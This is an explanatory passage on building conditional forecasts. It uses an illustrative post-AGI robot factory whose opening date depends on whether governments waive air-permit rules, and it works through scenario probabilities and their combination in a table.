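A conditional forecast gives separate dates for if the waiver is granted and if it isn't, along with the odds of each outcome. The waiver has to be defined specifically enough for people to agree later on whether it was granted. For example, "Will the US government exempt a new robot factory from its air construction permit by April 1, 2028?" has a clear answer, while "Will governments cut red tape?" is too vague.

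Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and a company applies in January 2028 to build a robot factory. The company has its own power supply and all its equipment, and construction takes 22 to 35 weeks. But the company may first have to measure air quality for a year. The odds below are invented, but the dates are calculated from the durations used earlier.

| What governments do | Odds | When the factory opens | Chance it opens by end of 2028 | Chance it opens by end of 2029 |
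|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant a waiver by April 2028 | 20% | September to December 2028 | 60% | 90% |
| Keep the rules but decide in three months | 30% | September 2028 to December 2029 | 20% | 70% |
| Keep the rules and take a year to decide | 50% | June 2029 to September 2030 | 0% | 40% |
| All cases combined | 100% | | 18% | 59% |

Even with a waiver, the chances of opening on time are below 100% because construction can go wrong. The forecaster gets the combined figure by multiplying each chance by the probability of its row and adding the results. For 2028, that is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 18%.

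If the air measurements already exist, a three-month decision lets the factory open as early as a waiver would. If they don't, the waiver saves a year, but the neighbors lose evidence of how polluted their air already is.

The 20% for the waiver can be the product of three estimates. Perhaps there is a 60% chance that the government wants a waiver, a 50% chance that it then finds a legal way in time, and a 70% chance that no court blocks it, which gives 21%. Each estimate has to assume that the previous step has happened, because a government that badly wants a waiver will also try harder to find a legal way. For a US factory, the 50% looks too high, since Congress would have to change the law within three months.

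If the probability of a waiver rises from 20% to 40%, and that of the slowest case falls by the same amount, the chance of opening by the end of 2028 rises from 18% to 30%. The chance of opening by the end of 2029 rises less, from 59% to 69%. Forecasters who agree about the engineering but disagree about the politics should therefore differ most about the earliest dates.

The 60% chance of opening in 2028 with a waiver also reflects the money and other help a government would probably offer if it were alarmed enough to suspend its rules.

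All these figures also assume that AGI arrives by the end of 2027. If the chance of that is 10%, the chance that AGI arrives by then and the factory opens by the end of 2028 is 1.8%.
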